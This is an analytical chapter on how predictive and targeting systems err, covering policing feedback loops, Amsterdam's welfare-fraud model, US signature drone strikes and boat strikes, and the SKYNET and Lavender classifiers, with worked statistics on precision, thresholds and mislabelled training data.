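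The agency in this example makes a crude mistake, but a more reasonable rule can fail too. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a police force with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer draws a ball from an urn, visits area A if it is red or area B if it is black, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, he or she adds another ball of the same colour. The officer thus visits each area in proportion to the crime on record there.

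When the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits to A is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's long-run share will average 60%, and the officer may never learn from patrolling that the two areas have the same crime rate.

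When the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Let *n*_A and *n*_B be the numbers of balls for each area, and λ_A and λ_B the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The probability that the next ball added belongs to B is

*n*_B λ_B ÷ (*n*_A λ_A + *n*_B λ_B).

With equal numbers of balls and crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, this is 11 ÷ 21, or 52.4%. B should also get that share of patrols if patrols are to match crime. But each extra ball for B makes the next visit to B more likely, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100%. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, a fair split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier of two areas, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Including crimes that residents reported themselves reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

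The proposed remedy is for the system to ignore some of the crimes officers find. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the system should ignore 90% of the crimes they find there and only 10% of those they find in B. An officer who chose each day's area by tossing a fair coin would also learn the true rates.

Random checks will therefore break the loop in a benefits system if everyone has a known chance of selection and the model learns from the random cases alone. The model can also learn from the other cases if it gives less weight to people who were more likely to be selected. Without such weights, mixing a few random cases into a large file of suspicious ones reduces the problem but does not remove it. The random sample must also be large enough. At a fraud rate of 5%, 100 checks in a group will find about five cases of fraud, and a difference of seven in one group against three in another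 could easily be due to chance. Random selection does not help if reviewers judge one group more harshly. Ensign and colleagues assume that police discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and warn that their remedy may fail if that assumption is wrong.

It is unclear how much a feedback loop contributed to the Dutch disparities. A runaway loop would tend to widen the gap, but the odds ratio fell between 2014 and 2018. Using nationality as an input was enough to make the selection unequal from the start.

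### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of model that let people trace scores back to individual inputs, because reviewers in the Dutch childcare case had been unable to do so. It also tested the model for bias and gave journalists the code. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results.

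The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so it covered only people officials had already chosen to investigate. Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home. That policy treated everyone as a suspect, but it would have produced results for people officials had no reason to suspect.

The first version flagged many more foreign applicants than Dutch ones:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
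|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but better by the last, because a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right. The measures can disagree because the city's labels marked about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. When these rates differ between groups, reducing the gap in false positive rates will generally widen the gap on another measure. The labels did not show whether the true rates differed, because the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

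Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It retrained the model, giving less weight to applicants of non-Western nationality with real errors and more weight to those with none, and did the reverse for applicants of Western nationality. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. The city stated in a public register that the model was better than its staff at picking out applications worth investigating.

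From June to August 2023, the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

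Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so a model trained on those cases could easily overestimate fraud among recipients as a whole. Raising the threshold would have corrected that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part, because a pilot of this size can produce only a few wrong flags in each group.

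The project's manager wanted another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with such bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

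## Signature strikes on unidentified people

American drone crews in Pakistan's border region killed people for seeming to behave like militants, without knowing their names. Amsterdam's caseworkers, by contrast, knew whose applications they were reading.

In a signature strike, the attacker chooses people by their observed behaviour, without knowing who they are. Strikes on named individuals are called personality strikes. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law's *Living Under Drones* (2012) reports that George W. Bush's administration mostly pursued named leaders and that Barack Obama's made far more use of signature strikes. By September 2012, Obama's administration had carried out 292 drone strikes in Pakistan, more than five times as many as Bush's. The number of these that were signature strikes is secret.

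A signature strike is based on a "pattern of life", a record of what people at a place do over hours or weeks. Analysts watch drone video and note who visits a compound, which vehicles they use and whether they carry weapons. They combine this with intercepted calls and informants' reports, then judge whether the routine looks like that of fighters or of a family. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) describes how a strike is then approved. An intelligence officer presents the case to a commander, and the drone's crew can add what it has seen. Software estimates the likely harm to bystanders, a lawyer checks the plan against the rules of engagement, and a commander or political official decides. Apart from that estimate and some statistical scoring of phone records, people make most of the judgements in this process.

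The government has never published the list of signatures. Officials told The New York Times in 2012 that people in an area of known terrorist activity were probably up to no good, and some joked that the CIA took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a training camp. The value of any signature depends on how often innocent people show it too. If nine in ten militant gatherings in a district included armed men, but so did six in ten village meetings, the sight of guns would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. (These figures are invented, but guns are common in the border region.)

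### Datta Khel, March 2011

On 17 March 2011, about 40 men sat in two circles at a bus depot in Datta Khel, North Waziristan. They were holding a jirga, a local assembly, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Most were government-appointed elders or local police. A Pakistani brigadier said the elders had told the army about the meeting ten days earlier. Four men from a local Taliban group also came, because the elders could not settle the dispute without them. At about 10:45 a.m., a drone fired at least two missiles into the gathering.

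An Associated Press investigation named 42 dead and identified 38 of them as civilians or tribal police, which would leave at most four militants. American officials insisted that everyone killed was an insurgent. They put the death toll at about half the villagers' figure, based on how many people were visible on their video.

The CIA has not published its reasons for the attack, so outsiders cannot be certain that it was a signature strike. The official defence suggests that it was, because it appeals to the men's behaviour. One unnamed official said that some of the men were clearly connected to al-Qaeda and that all of them "acted in a manner consistent with A.Q.-linked militants". But a jirga attended by four Taliban members looks much like a Taliban meeting from the air.

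Misreading may not fully explain the attack. *Opaque Transparency* (2016), a report by Reprieve, a human rights group that represents victims of drone strikes, says the American ambassador tried to stop the attack but the CIA went ahead. It also cites news reports that the agency was retaliating for Pakistan's detention of a CIA contractor.

### Two hostages, January 2015

In April 2015 Obama announced that an American strike three months earlier had killed two aid workers held hostage by al-Qaeda, Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian. They were in a compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American member of al-Qaeda. The White House said it had aimed at the compound and had not known Farouq was there. That makes this a signature strike by the usual definition, although officials avoided the term.

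According to Obama, hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe that the compound belonged to al-Qaeda and that no civilians were inside. They were right about the compound but wrong about the civilians. Captors keep hostages indoors, out of a drone's view, so extra hours of video made the analysts more confident without showing them who was in the back rooms. Newspapers reported that the CIA expected to kill four people and afterwards saw six bodies.

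Officials identified the extra two because Western governments had been searching for them. Obama apologised to both families. Reprieve asked him to also apologise to the Pakistani and Yemeni families who had lost relatives to mistaken strikes.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later the US military tracked a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours and fired a missile at it as it pulled in at a family home. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American charity. The missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

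The attack was in substance a signature strike, because analysts did not know who Ahmadi was and inferred from his car, his stops and his luggage that he belonged to the Afghan branch of Islamic State (ISIS). The military did not use that term and presented the attack as self-defence against an imminent bombing.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led the military's review. The Intercept (2021) reported that he blamed communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Analysts expected an attack involving a white Corolla. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan. A laptop bag that Ahmadi's boss handed him matched intelligence about the airport bombing. He filled large containers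 with water because the supply at his home was unreliable, and the analysts took them for explosives. Documents quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* show that analysts also took a package in his boot for explosives, "based on the careful handling and size of the material".

Early suspicion is harmful because it changes how much each new observation seems to prove. Five acts that an aid worker is just as likely to perform as a bomber should leave the odds unchanged. But an analyst who already suspects the driver might think each act three times as likely from a bomber, and would then multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. A suspicion of 1 in 250 would become roughly an even chance without any new evidence. The driver performed many such acts during the eight hours of surveillance.

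Said recommended that someone outside the team check its reading of the video and ask what else the footage might show. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that a child was visible in footage of the compound two minutes before the launch. Said found no violation of the laws of war and asked people to remember the stress the force was under after the airport attack.

The Kabul analysts were not unusually careless. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of alleged civilian deaths from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Before a 2015 strike on two homes in Mosul that killed four civilians, analysts took men opening a gate for cars as a sign of "access control" at an ISIS headquarters. They saw no weapons but discounted this, reasoning that ISIS fighters hide them.

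Near Raqqa in 2016, a task force searching for an explosives factory hit a truck leaving a walled compound. The flash seemed to show explosives going off inside the truck, so commanders approved strikes on three buildings. A later assessment found that the flash had probably been the strike's own blast reflecting off a nearby building, and that the supposed factory was more likely a cotton gin.

The military's records list misidentification as a cause in 4% of the incidents in which the military accepted that civilians had died. Khan and other New York Times reporters visited casualty sites and found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents there. The two sets of cases differ, so the gap does not measure how many errors the military missed, but reporters at a site can learn who lived in a house, which analysts usually cannot learn from video.

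### How the dead become militants

John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in June 2011 that drones had not caused "a single collateral death" in nearly a year. Reprieve compares this claim with CIA records, later leaked, that listed one civilian death, in a strike on 22 April 2011. If that was the only civilian death the agency accepted, it had recorded everyone killed at Datta Khel five weeks earlier as a militant. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that tracks the strikes, examined ten attacks from the period Brennan described and found that they had killed at least 45 civilians.

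The New York Times reported in 2012 that the administration counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence later proved him innocent. Under such a rule, recorded accuracy depends on how hard anyone investigates the deaths. Say a series of strikes kills 100 unidentified men, 40 of whom are combatants, and relatives prove that three were innocent. Then 97% of the dead will be recorded as combatants, when the true figure is 40%. Officials who rely on the record will see no reason to change the signatures that led to the strikes.

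In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence published the first official totals. By this count, 473 strikes outside war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015 killed 64 to 116 civilians and 2,372 to 2,581 combatants, so civilians made up at most about 5% of the dead. The Bureau counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same years, around six times as many.

The government argued that it had intelligence outsiders lacked and that militants spread false reports of civilian deaths. It also denied that it treated all military-age men near a target as combatants. The Bureau worked from press reports, court papers and field interviews, any of which can be wrong. The government's totals were not broken down by strike or country, so outsiders could not check how it had classified the men at Datta Khel. New America, an American think tank, handled the uncertainty better by keeping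 a separate category for people it could not classify. According to Reprieve, New America's figures for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia included about 350 people in that category and another 373 to 448 known civilians.

Personality strikes also kill unidentified people. Leaked military documents published in 2015 covered Operation Haymaker, a special forces campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. During one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets. The military recorded the others as "enemies killed in action" unless evidence showed otherwise. Some surely were enemies, since commanders travel with bodyguards and fellow fighters, but the documents do not show how many.

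Officials can continue to call the dead legitimate targets even after discovering that the attackers got the wrong man. In February 2002 the CIA killed three men in Afghanistan, reportedly because one was tall enough to be Osama bin Laden. Later reports suggested they were villagers collecting scrap metal. A Pentagon spokeswoman said, "We do not know yet exactly who it was," but was convinced that it had been "an appropriate target". In May 2023 a strike in Syria meant for a senior al-Qaeda figure killed Lotfi Hassan Misto, a 56-year-old farmer. Just Security noted that, as doubts grew, one official told The Washington Post that the dead man was not the original target but was still al-Qaeda. The evidence was classified. A year later the military acknowledged that Misto was a civilian.

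### The "near certainty" standard

In May 2013, Obama announced stricter rules for strikes outside declared war zones. Officials would need near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Previously, "reasonable certainty" had been enough.

Raman and colleagues tried to measure the policy's effect in Pakistan with a regression discontinuity design. They took the Bureau's monthly estimates of civilian deaths, fitted one straight line to the months before a cut-off date and another to the months after it, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. If nothing else changed abruptly then, the gap is the effect of the policy. They estimated about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month, or two fewer per strike, and used a simulation to estimate that 320 deaths were avoided in total.

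The study's cut-off is July 2011, almost two years before Obama's speech. Former officials told the researchers that they had phased the standard in 18 to 30 months before the announcement, and a statistical search for breaks in the data pointed to mid-2011. By the Bureau's midpoint estimates, 607 civilians died before July 2011, 83 between then and the speech, and seven afterwards, so most of the improvement came before the public had heard of the policy.

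That search is also a weakness, because a date chosen partly for its sudden fall will tend to show one when tested. The size of the effect also depends on how many months the lines cover. With four years on either side, the estimate drops to about nine deaths a month. Under the study's most cautious test, neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Other things also changed in 2011. American commandos killed bin Laden in May, and newspapers reported that the White House gave diplomats more say over strikes after the row over Datta Khel. Raman and colleagues found no matching break in the number of strikes or in militant deaths, which counts against the idea that the CIA simply attacked less often. The study is reasonable evidence that closer scrutiny saved lives in Pakistan, but it cannot isolate the effect of the near-certainty rule. The rule was also less strict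 than it sounded. According to press reports from 2015 that Reprieve cites, Obama had secretly allowed signature strikes in Pakistan to continue. Officials also said they had been nearly certain that no civilians were in the compound where Weinstein and Lo Porto died.

### The case for attacking unnamed people

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, but not to know the names of the people attacked. A soldier who returns fire, for example, seldom knows who is shooting. A signature strike on a group of men in an armed conflict is lawful if their behaviour reliably shows that they belong to an enemy force and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

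Supporters add that insurgents conceal their identities and that waiting to learn their names may let them attack. In some places capture is impossible. Signature strikes have also killed leaders by luck. In June 2015 the CIA fired on suspected militants in Yemen and, according to press reports, learned only afterwards that it had killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the head of al-Qaeda's branch there. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law report that most Pakistanis oppose the drone campaign, but that some, including people in the border region, support strikes that kill terrorists, mainly because armed groups do so much harm to civilians.

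Signature strikes that happen to kill an important target make headlines, while a civilian killed in one may be recorded as a militant, so the successes are a poor guide to how well the method works. By one 2012 estimate, high-level targets made up only 2% of those killed by drones in Pakistan.

The legal case also depends on the signature correctly identifying fighters. A man is not a militant just because he lives near militants or sits in a meeting with four of them. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders have had to presume since 2023 that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law permits deliberate killing only to prevent an imminent threat to life. Hathaway and Khan argue that recklessly killing civilians can be a war crime even when the attacker calls it a mistake, and that states that keep making the same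 errors may have a duty to fix the system that produces them.

### The boat strikes since 2025

On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a speedboat that had left Venezuela and killed all 11 people on board. It has since attacked dozens more boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it suspected of smuggling drugs. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, counted 81 destroyed vessels by 1 December 2026. Two more people died in a strike on 5 December. According to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), the military said that "confirmed intelligence" showed the vessel was involved in trafficking, but it published no evidence.

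President Trump described the people on the first boat as "positively identified" members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, KEYT reported. But Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, said after an October 2025 briefing that the administration did not know the identities of everyone it had killed. According to her account in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing* (2025), officials at the briefing said they did not need to identify individuals and only had to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate.

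The connection could be "as much as three hops away", according to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. A hop is a link from one person to the next. If each person had 50 contacts and none overlapped, three hops from a single gang member would reach 125,000 people. Real contacts overlap, so the group would be smaller, but it would still include many fishermen, mechanics and cousins.

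These attacks resemble signature strikes because the military selects a boat and does not need to know who is in it. Officials may know more than they disclose, since the intelligence reportedly draws on informants and intercepted communications. Some of the people on board may well have been smuggling drugs.

The main legal dispute is whether that would justify killing them. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels and is acting in self-defence, and a classified Justice Department opinion supports this position. Former government lawyers reply that there is no such conflict, so the people on the boats are civilians whom the authorities should arrest, as they did for decades.

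Survivors offered a rare chance to test the label. Jacobs said officials conceded that they lacked enough evidence to hold or try the survivors of one attack. The government had been willing to kill these men on that evidence, though it may not have wanted to reveal its sources in court, as with the watchlist.

The number of people on the first boat also raised doubt about whether they were all smugglers. Smugglers had little reason to put 11 people on one boat, and almost every later strike killed between one and four. Turse (2026), in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, reports that a senior officer told lawmakers in a classified briefing that some of the 11 may have been victims of human trafficking.

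The Pentagon's unreleased report on civilian casualties in 2025 nevertheless counts no civilians among the more than 120 people killed on boats that year, according to two officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026). The same report counts 153 civilians killed by American strikes in Yemen. If the officer was right about the trafficking victims, the count of zero for the boat strikes was already wrong after the first one.

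## SKYNET, Lavender and the scoring of suspected militants

The analysts behind a signature strike can watch only a few places at once, but intelligence agencies have also used software to look for suspicious behaviour across whole populations. They trained it on known militants, then used it to score everyone else by resemblance to them. Leaks and interviews have revealed two such systems. The American one, SKYNET, searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers, and the Israeli one, Lavender, scored the people of Gaza. Neither was a language model, though Israeli intelligence has since developed one.

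### How a classifier scores a population

SKYNET was a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples how to sort people into categories. Lavender was also a classifier, according to its users. To build one, engineers collect examples of people they believe to be militants and of people they assume are not. They describe each person by features, which are measurable facts such as how often a phone changes location. The software finds combinations of features that separate the two groups, uses them to score everyone else and flags anyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

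The score measures how closely a person resembles the training examples of militants. If a tenth of the "militants" in the training data are really firefighters, the classifier will learn to flag firefighters too, and a test that uses the same labels will count each flagged firefighter as a correct identification. With only a handful of examples, the classifier may learn the habits of one circle of acquaintances instead of those of militants in general.

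### SKYNET's seven couriers

The CIA found Osama bin Laden partly by tracing the calls of a man who carried his messages, so the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had good reason to look for other couriers. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of secret slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, describes an attempt to find them. The agency had records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan and knew of seven that belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders.

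The records held metadata, such as where a phone was and when it made or received calls, but not what anyone said. The analysts calculated 80 features from these records. The couriers' phones, for example, had connected to more mobile masts than usual because their owners travelled a lot. The Intercept (2015) reported that another presentation listed frequent changes of SIM card, overnight trips and phones that only received calls.

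The NSA tested its methods by hiding each of the seven courier phones in turn, training the software on the other six and checking how the hidden phone scored against 100,000 random Pakistani phones. It assumed the users of those random phones were innocent. The simplest method averaged the courier phones' features and measured how far each phone was from that average. The best method was a random forest, which builds many decision trees and combines their votes. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone, such as whether it made more than three overnight trips in a month.

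The slides give the false positive rate at a threshold that caught half the couriers, which is a recall of 50%. The last column below applies each rate to all 55 million phones:

| Method | False positive rate at 50% recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 27.5 million |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 |
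| Random forest, extra training examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Nobody outside the government knows how many couriers there were. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the best version would correctly flag 50 of them along with 4,400 innocent ones, a precision of about 1%. Without the extra training examples, precision would be 0.05%. With 100 couriers, the system would need a likelihood ratio of about 550,000 for half its flags to be correct. The best version's ratio was 6,250, which is far higher than those of courtroom risk scores but still far too low. The 0.008% false positive rate is also a fragile estimate, since it is based on only eight of the 100,000 phones in the test.

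The extra examples were loosely labelled. Analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. But a number can appear in such a report because it belongs to a courier's brother or landlord. Selecting phones by their travel patterns also trained the classifier on what analysts already believed about couriers. With the extra examples, the false positive rate fell, but the results got slightly worse on another measure, which rewards ranking the hidden courier near the very top.

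An agency need not pursue everyone above a threshold, and the NSA also looked at only the 500 phones with the highest scores. It already had 21 of them under surveillance, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average, so the scores were informative. But the agency also watched many people who were not couriers. Among the top hits, The Intercept found members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 phones might have belonged to undiscovered couriers, as the NSA hoped, or to innocent people such as lorry drivers.

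### A journalist who travelled like a courier

The analysts thought that the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan. He was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed bin Laden several times. The slide about him gives a terrorist watchlist number and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera.

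Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. Letters from bin Laden's last hideout support the denial. In them, bin Laden treats Zaidan as a reporter whose documentary he hopes to influence from a distance, and worries that the Americans might be tracking Zaidan without the reporter's knowledge.

Zaidan's watchlist number suggests that the government already had a file on him, so SKYNET probably did not create the false label. His phone moved like a courier's because a reporter who meets militants makes many of the same journeys. The analysts offered his high score as an example of what their system could do. But if his contacts with al-Qaeda had put him on the watchlist, the score reflected the same behaviour and did not independently corroborate the label.

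### Patrick Ball's criticism

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reviewed the slides for the technology site Ars Technica in 2016. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes him as saying that if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing, its assessment was "completely bullshit".

The NSA left each courier phone out of the training data before testing on it, but it may not have done the same for the ordinary phones. The slides do not make clear whether the 100,000 in the test were also in the training data. If they were, the software had already learned to treat those phones as innocent, and the false positive rate would be higher among the other 55 million.

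Ball's criticism, in comments to SC Magazine, was milder and holds up better. He called random forests a good method but said the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. All seven phones belonged to people who served the same leadership, and the NSA's analysis found that they mostly clustered together. If the software learns from six and finds the seventh, that shows it can recognise another member of the same circle, but not a courier from a different network. Seven is also too few to measure recall. A threshold that would catch only one courier in five in the long run has about a 15% chance of catching at least three of any seven.

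### No known strike

No public evidence ties a drone strike to a SKYNET score. It is reasonable to suspect a link, because Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". But officials cannot have treated every flag as a target. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* compares the 99,000 potential false alarms with the 3,994 people whom American drones had reportedly killed in Pakistan since 2004. It also notes that the NSA may have later refined or abandoned the method described in the slides.

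Zaidan sued in 2017, arguing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people the United States meant to kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let him cite the leaked slides but dismissed his claim as speculation because he had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. The ruling left open whether he was on a kill list, since someone in his position could not find out who else was on the SKYNET list or what had happened to them.

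### Lavender's 37,000 suspects

In Gaza, by contrast, Israeli officers say they used scores to choose people to bomb. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, draws on anonymous interviews with six intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Before each attack, analysts checked the man's rank, where he lived and when he was at home. In October 2023 the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. Tens of thousands of men were too many to investigate one by one, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

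Lavender scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a man Lavender had marked entered his family's house. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed an attack on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, so one mistaken identification could lead to the deaths of a whole family.

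### What "90% accuracy" measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and concluded that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then told officers to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order, without examining the intelligence behind it.

Everyone in the sample had already been marked, so the 90% is an estimate of precision, the share of marked people who were militants. If it applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. It does not mean that Lavender wrongly marked 10% of all innocent people, which would have put well over 200,000 of them on the list.

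If Gaza had 40,000 militants, 3,700 wrong flags among the other 2.26 million people would be a false positive rate of about 0.16%. SKYNET's random forest had almost the same rate, 0.18%, before the NSA added the extra examples, and nearly all of its flags would have been wrong. Lavender could reach 90% precision with a similar rate because militants would have been nearly 2% of Gaza's population, while couriers may have been two in a million in Pakistan. The 0.16% figure also makes Lavender look more accurate than it was, because it counts every unmarked child and grandmother as a correct decision. The rate among civilian men was probably several times higher.

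The check could not measure recall, the share of all militants that Lavender flagged, because nobody sampled the people it had not marked. Assuming 33,300 flags were correct, Lavender would have found 83% of the militants if there were 40,000 in total, but only 56% if there were 60,000.

It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 says they tested for "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed its police. If the checkers used a broad definition, they would have confirmed wrong labels instead of catching them. That could matter far more than sampling error, which for a sample of 300 would put the true figure between about 87% and 93%.

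The result also applied only to the list as it stood that week. An officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, so precision usually falls, but +972 reports no second check. In an invented example, staff sample a list of 20,000 people that is 90% correct. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, of whom 60% are militants. Precision across all 37,000 is now 76%, with 8,800 people wrongly marked, but officers still quote 90%.

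The war may have made Lavender's scores less reliable. A 2021 book by the then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, recommends looking for people who often change their phones or addresses. The book does not mention Lavender, which may have used different features. But if Lavender did use these, it would have scored people as more suspicious for fleeing their homes.

### Loose labels and borrowed phones

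One of +972's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data, along with employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The system therefore learned to pick out people who communicated as these civilians did. B. said that when the army defined operatives more broadly, Lavender brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

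Besides mislabelling those people, Lavender mistook some residents for militants, for example when a resident had the same name and nickname as a militant. Mistaken identities also arose because people in Gaza constantly swapped, lent and lost phones during the war, and the software that matched numbers to owners could not keep up. A militant might receive a high score and then give his phone to his son or brother. B. said that the army would then bomb the new owner at home with his family, and that this error was common.

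### The 20-second review

The officers said their only check on a junior suspect's identity before a strike was whether the target was male, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. An officer could often tell by listening to the target's voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day and said he had "zero added value as a human".

This check might reveal that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had passed it to his son. It also could not clear a male civil defence worker.

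At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,200 hours, or five weeks' work for 30 people. That is a small commitment for an army at war, though ten minutes would not have been enough for the kind of investigation that used to precede an attack on a commander.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that an army has no time in war to investigate every junior militant, so it must accept the machine's errors. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He had a point about grief, but people in the same army lowered the threshold during the same weeks.

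According to these officers, their superiors had made trusting the machine official policy, so automation bias was more than a habit of individual reviewers. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would have achieved little if they had no time or instructions to look further.

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to The Guardian. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not a list of people eligible for attack. It also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

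That last denial is hard to reconcile with what one of its own commanders had said in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In footage obtained by +972, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not call it Lavender, and he said that people made the final decisions and that the system had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021.

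IDF (2024), a longer statement that the military updated in October 2026, makes a narrower denial. It calls the claim that the military's tools choose targets autonomously "completely false". Under the military's rules, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it and an operational commander must decide whether to strike. The rules also forbid relying on Lavender alone and require commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians separately for each attack.

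The statement mostly sets out what the rules require, so it cannot refute the officers' account of what they did. An analyst who approves a target after listening to a voice for 20 seconds has arguably broken the rule on independent review, but the paperwork would still show a human decision. The rules also make the officers' accusation more serious, because it implies that the army authorised a practice its own procedures forbade.

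Some details of that story are better supported than others. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, and several described the male-only check. Only B. reported the 20 seconds and the lowered threshold, and only one source described the training data. B. also said that officers checked more carefully at first, so his 20-second figure applies to a later stage and to the junior targets he handled, not to every Israeli strike. No independent body has published an audit of Lavender's scores. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to the systems. A log of how long each analyst had a file open before approving it would settle much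 of the argument over the 20 seconds.

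## Project Maven and the Minab school strike

Better records would also help establish how much AI contributes to mistakes in American airstrikes. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, investigated the case with The Independent, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped with any particular strike.

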